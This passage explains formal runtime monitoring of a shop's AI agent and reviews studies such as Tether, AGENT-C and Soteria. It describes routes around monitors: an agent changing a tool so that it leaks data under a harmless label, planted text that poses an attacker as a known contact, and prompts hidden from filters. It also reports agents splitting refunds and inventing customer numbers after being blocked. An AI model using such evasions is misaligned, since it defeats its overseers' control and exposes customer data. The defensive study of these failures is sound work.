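4. Any other action changes neither the state nor the pending reads.

A blocked send never happens, so the trace does not include it. Both statements therefore remain true after any number of actions, and rule 3 holds for every trace.

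The argument does not use the agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow. Aₜ does not appear in it, so the result still holds if the agent changes between any two actions.

### Three conditions, and how a tool breaks one

The proof is about labels in a table. It supports a conclusion about customer data only under three conditions:

1. Every action passes through the filter.
2. Nobody changes the filter, its rules or its record of the current state. A filter that restarts in Open every morning forgets yesterday's pending reads.
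3. The labels are true. Every action that sends data out has the label "send", every action that gives the agent customer data has the label "read", and only a person's approval has the label "approval".

The staff can secure the first two with permissions, as a reference monitor requires. The third is harder to secure because it depends on what each tool does, and the agent writes tools.

Suppose the agent writes a tool named "save report", which puts a summary in a shared folder. The staff read the code and correctly label the tool "other". A month later the agent improves the tool by having an outside website turn each summary into a PDF. The agent then reads a customer record, which moves the automaton to Held, and calls "save report". The filter finds the label "other" and allows the call, which sends the customer's details to the website. The proof is still correct because the trace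 of labels contains no "send".

If ℓ(a) is the label of action a, the proof covers the sequence ℓ(a₁), ℓ(a₂), … while the harm depends on the actions themselves. The missing link for sends is

a sends data out ⇒ ℓ(a) = send

The labels only need to avoid understating what a tool can do. Labelling a harmless tool "send" causes false alarms, but labelling a sending tool "other" causes a leak. The staff can therefore treat every new or edited tool as both reading and sending until somebody has reviewed it. They can also run "save report" without network access, which prevents it from sending anything even if the agent changes its code.

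### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's paper on security automata also sets out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run and can stop it. Whether a trace satisfies the policy must depend on that trace alone. Any violation must happen at a definite step, and nothing later in the trace may repair it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Rules 2 and 3 both qualify.

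A filter that can only block actions cannot enforce the rule "every complaint eventually gets an answer", because no finite trace violates it; the answer could always come later. Adding a 48-hour deadline creates a definite moment of failure, but blocking still doesn't help. The filter can report that the deadline has passed, but it can't write the answer or stop time from passing.

A monitor also cannot check some secrecy requirements, because it has only the trace that occurred. Suppose the shop wants nobody to be able to tell from the agent's replies whether a certain person is a customer. The reply "We can't find that order" is harmless if the agent would give it whether or not she is a customer, but revealing if it would give it only when she isn't. To distinguish these cases, the monitor would have to compare what the agent would write if she were a customer with what it would write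 if she weren't.

### Shields for agents that learn

A monitor that blocks only the final, harmful step may act too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, look further ahead. Their method starts with a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and computes the largest set W of states such that

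s ∈ W ⇒ s is safe, and some action leads back into W whatever the environment does

The resulting "shield" permits only actions that are certain to stay within W. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank must not overflow, but its valve can't switch back immediately. The shield therefore closes the valve while there is still room for the water that will arrive before it could act again. The shop would have a similar problem if its agent could promise refunds that the shop had to honour, because a filter on payments would intervene only after the promise was binding.

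A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice and replace an unsafe one. The guarantee holds during and after training, whatever learning method the agent uses and however it changes its weights. But the guarantee depends on the model of the environment, which people have to write. If the model omits a harmful action, the shield permits it, and an agent that earns rewards for that action will learn to take it.

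### Labels from what a program does

The staff could watch what a tool does instead of relying on its name. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that does this. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another machine. A proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates these records into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" and checks them against its rules. It applies the file changes and forwards the network requests only if the rules allow them. With this monitor, "save report" would count as an upload the first time it contacted the website.

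Tether also gives each file a sensitivity level, which carries over when its data is copied to another file. In the paper's example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless status report to an outside site. After the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command, even if the inventory first passed through several temporary files.

The policy has 24 rules, written in the proof language Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for it, including that secret data never enters the agent's context and never reaches an outside machine. Each has the form

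for every trace τ, the state after τ is not a bad state

and the proofs use induction over traces of any length, as the proof of rule 3 does. A language model drafts the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

To test the system, the researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, some of which included an attack. They used the same rules for every task but set file sensitivities and permitted sites from each task's description. The comparison was with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands:

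| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's rules in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can model, so it leaves out runs with background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so the policy may do worse on new tasks. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require judging content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent might put harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit.

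Tether's third condition has no proof either. The translation from system calls to actions is ordinary software, which the researchers could only test. They told a language model to get past the monitor in ten tasks, and at first 40% of its attempts succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. By the third version, no attempt succeeded. When the translation is uncertain, Tether uses the worst case, so it counts a search through all files as reading the secret ones. That caused 17 of its 74 false alarms.

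Labels based on names take less work to produce but are much less accurate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five general rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Each rule requires an approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The paper uses an existing monitor to apply the rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks. On AgentDojo, where instructions hidden in an agent's data are meant to misdirect it, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3% of the benchmark's 123 harmless runs. On STAC, which chains together calls that look harmless individually, they flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks. On R-Judge, they flagged only 23.6% of 301 unsafe records, and 16.3% of 270 safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge comes from the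 content of text, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, which rules about the order of actions can't detect.

A second monitor, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 attacks on STAC, so the logic wasn't at fault. But the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. The labels were also unreliable. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to risk categories by matching words in their names, and this was exactly right for 47 of the 54 tools they had labelled by hand. At first the pattern "ack", meant to find approvals, also matched unrelated tools from the Slack tests.

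A more specific rule flagged bank transfers only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. It reduced flags on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. When the researchers planted one line that presented the attacker as a known contact, 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged passed. They closed this gap by accepting a recipient as known only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the monitor.

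### Blocking without stranding the agent

A monitor that blocks everything satisfies any safety property, so a proof of safety does not show that the agent can still do its job. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that tries to find a permitted alternative whenever it rejects a call. Before each tool call, a solver adds the new call to the trace and looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, the model has to write a different call. With open models, AGENT-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and keep the text before it.

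Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace has obeyed the rules so far, it still obeys them after AGENT-C releases another call. The proof assumes that the set of tools is fixed and that no other process changes the data behind them. An agent that writes its own tools violates the first assumption, so someone would have to extend the rules for each new tool.

The tests used 165 customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline, plus 34 in which a customer wanted something the policy forbids. AGENT-C had no violations. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the shop's 17 forbidden cases (29.4%). Claude completed 80.5% of ordinary shop tasks within the rules with AGENT-C, compared with 76.5% without it. However, one open model completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec, the simpler rule system described at the start, than with AGENT-C (38.7%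 against 35.8%). That model took 480 seconds on average to do ordinary tasks under AGENT-C, 44% longer than without any guard.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the check to before the agent's first action. The agent writes a plan with branches for different outcomes, and a program verifier called Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the plan fails this check, the agent can revise it up to eight times. The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for alternatives.

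On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were:

| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

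The completion rates are more informative than the zero violations, because a correct monitor prevents every violation of the rules it enforces. Plans alone left 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, and adding the monitor eliminated them. The plans seem to have kept the agent productive. On the shop tasks, three guards without verified plans cut Opus's completion rate from 53.5% to between 35.1% and 44.7%.

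*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a much larger loss. In one of those studies, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions in customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents that couldn't pass an identity check made up customer numbers and kept trying after the guard blocked those too. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". They hypothesize that a refusal puts an agent in a situation its training rarely covered, where each mistake leads to more unfamiliar situations. The number of mistakes over T steps could then grow with T² instead of T.

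The survey gives the 5% figure its lowest certainty grade because the figure comes from a single study with two open models. Results from Soteria and AGENT-C suggest that the loss is avoidable when the agent has a workable alternative. In the shop, the agent should therefore have a way to request approval for a blocked refund. Otherwise it may look for another way to issue the refund, as it did when it learned to split refunds.

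### The rule and the harm it stands for

The automaton for rule 3 has a weakness that the proof did not reveal. If the agent reads a customer's record and a person approves sending the address to a courier, the automaton returns to Open. The agent may then send the customer's whole purchase history to anyone until it reads another record. The formal rule allows this because it does not link an approval to a particular file or recipient, although the staff surely meant approvals to be narrower.

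They could have found the problem by having a solver check the property "nothing leaves except what a person approved". It would have returned the counterexample "read, approval, send, send". But somebody has to think of the property first, and a person who forgot the case when writing the rule may forget it again when checking.

Formal rules written by language models are a particular concern. Models usually get the grammar of formal languages right, but they can get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated plain descriptions into a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The evidence is thin here too, but in tests by Kamath and colleagues, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the shop's policy gave the same results as rules written by hand. Manual review doesn't remove every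 error. After checking their rules clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others when they audited the results.

Soteria also relies on descriptions of what each tool requires and returns. It aborts a task if a tool's result contradicts the description. The altered "save report" would pass this check, because it still saves a report and returns the same confirmation as before.

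For rule 1, the staff want to guarantee that no reply misleads a customer about her health, but they can't prove this because it has no formal definition. They could prove that no reply containing both "guaranteed" and "cure" ever reaches a customer.

### Judging code that the agent wrote

If the staff can't read every script, a program might do it for them, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what such a program can achieve. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

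The reason is easy to see for the property "this script sends customer data out". Take any program P that sends nothing itself, and build a script with two lines:

1. Run P.
2. Send the customer list to an outside address.

Suppose a script sends data if and only if a program P finishes. A checker that could correctly judge whether any such script sends data could also determine whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for programs in general. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states to check them all.

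The shop can still use a filter that accepts only the scripts it can prove harmless and refuses the rest. Because of the theorem, this filter will refuse some harmless scripts, but the theorem doesn't force it to accept any harmful ones. The staff can reduce the number of harmless scripts refused by limiting scripts to a simple language, for example one that can only call named tools and repeat a step for each item in a list. A checker can follow every path through such a script.

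A filter can also require the agent to supply the proof. In George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), whoever writes a program attaches a proof that it obeys the rules, and the receiving computer only checks the proof. Checking is mechanical and much easier than finding a proof, so a small fixed checker can handle code from an untrusted author. This suits an agent that keeps changing, because a cleverer agent may find more proofs but can't get a false one past a correct checker. It is still an open question how much of an agent's everyday code could come with a proof.

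Rice's theorem does not affect rule 3's automaton or Tether, because both act on what a program is doing and do not predict what it will do.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Filters that judge text face a further limit even when the policy is clear. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient filter on prompts can work. An attacker can disguise a harmful prompt so that the model understands it but no filter with less computing power than the model can tell it from a harmless one. They also identify a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is intractable.

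The proofs rest on assumptions from cryptography. One, used in the proof about prompt filters, is that some puzzles take a certain amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. A model with enough computing time can read a request hidden in such a puzzle, but a filter with less can't. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The result also shows only that vulnerable models exist, not that any particular commercial model is vulnerable or that ordinary users would make the effort to hide requests this way.

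The proof requires a gap in computing power between the filter and the agent, and this gap can widen when the agent modifies itself. A word list uses almost no computing power and stays the same, while the agent may learn to interpret codes and formats that it couldn't handle before. Refusing every text that might hide something would not solve the problem, because the filter would also refuse harmless texts that look the same.

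Rules 2 and 3 avoid this difficulty because they require no interpretation. A refund request contains the amount as a number, and rule 3 holds every outgoing file after a read, regardless of its contents. The person who approves the file may still miss something hidden in it.

### When a system has to approve its own next checker

All these proofs assume that the checker stays the same. A system that improves itself without human help might also replace the checker, and would need to verify that the new one is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found a logical problem with this.

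Suppose the agent makes a change only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the change is safe. It now wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same policy with the same T. To approve the successor, it has to prove for every future change u:

if T proves that u is safe, then u is safe

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out in general. Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ. The agent would therefore have to be able to prove in advance that each future change is safe, although the point of having a successor is to leave those decisions to it.

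The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. If T₅ can prove T₄ reliable, T₄ can prove T₃ reliable, and so on down to T₀, an agent that starts with T₅ can replace its checker five times. Once it reaches T₀, it can't approve another checker this way. Later researchers have proposed ways around this limit, including agents that reason with probabilities instead of strict proofs, but no current product works like this.

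The obstacle matters much less for a fixed filter. If the staff want a faster version of rule 3's automaton, they can compare its verdicts with the old one's in all eight combinations of two states and four kinds of action, so no system has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Even when replacing a checker that accepts proofs, people can trust the original for reasons outside T, such as years of use and independent review, and then verify that the replacement accepts nothing the original would reject.
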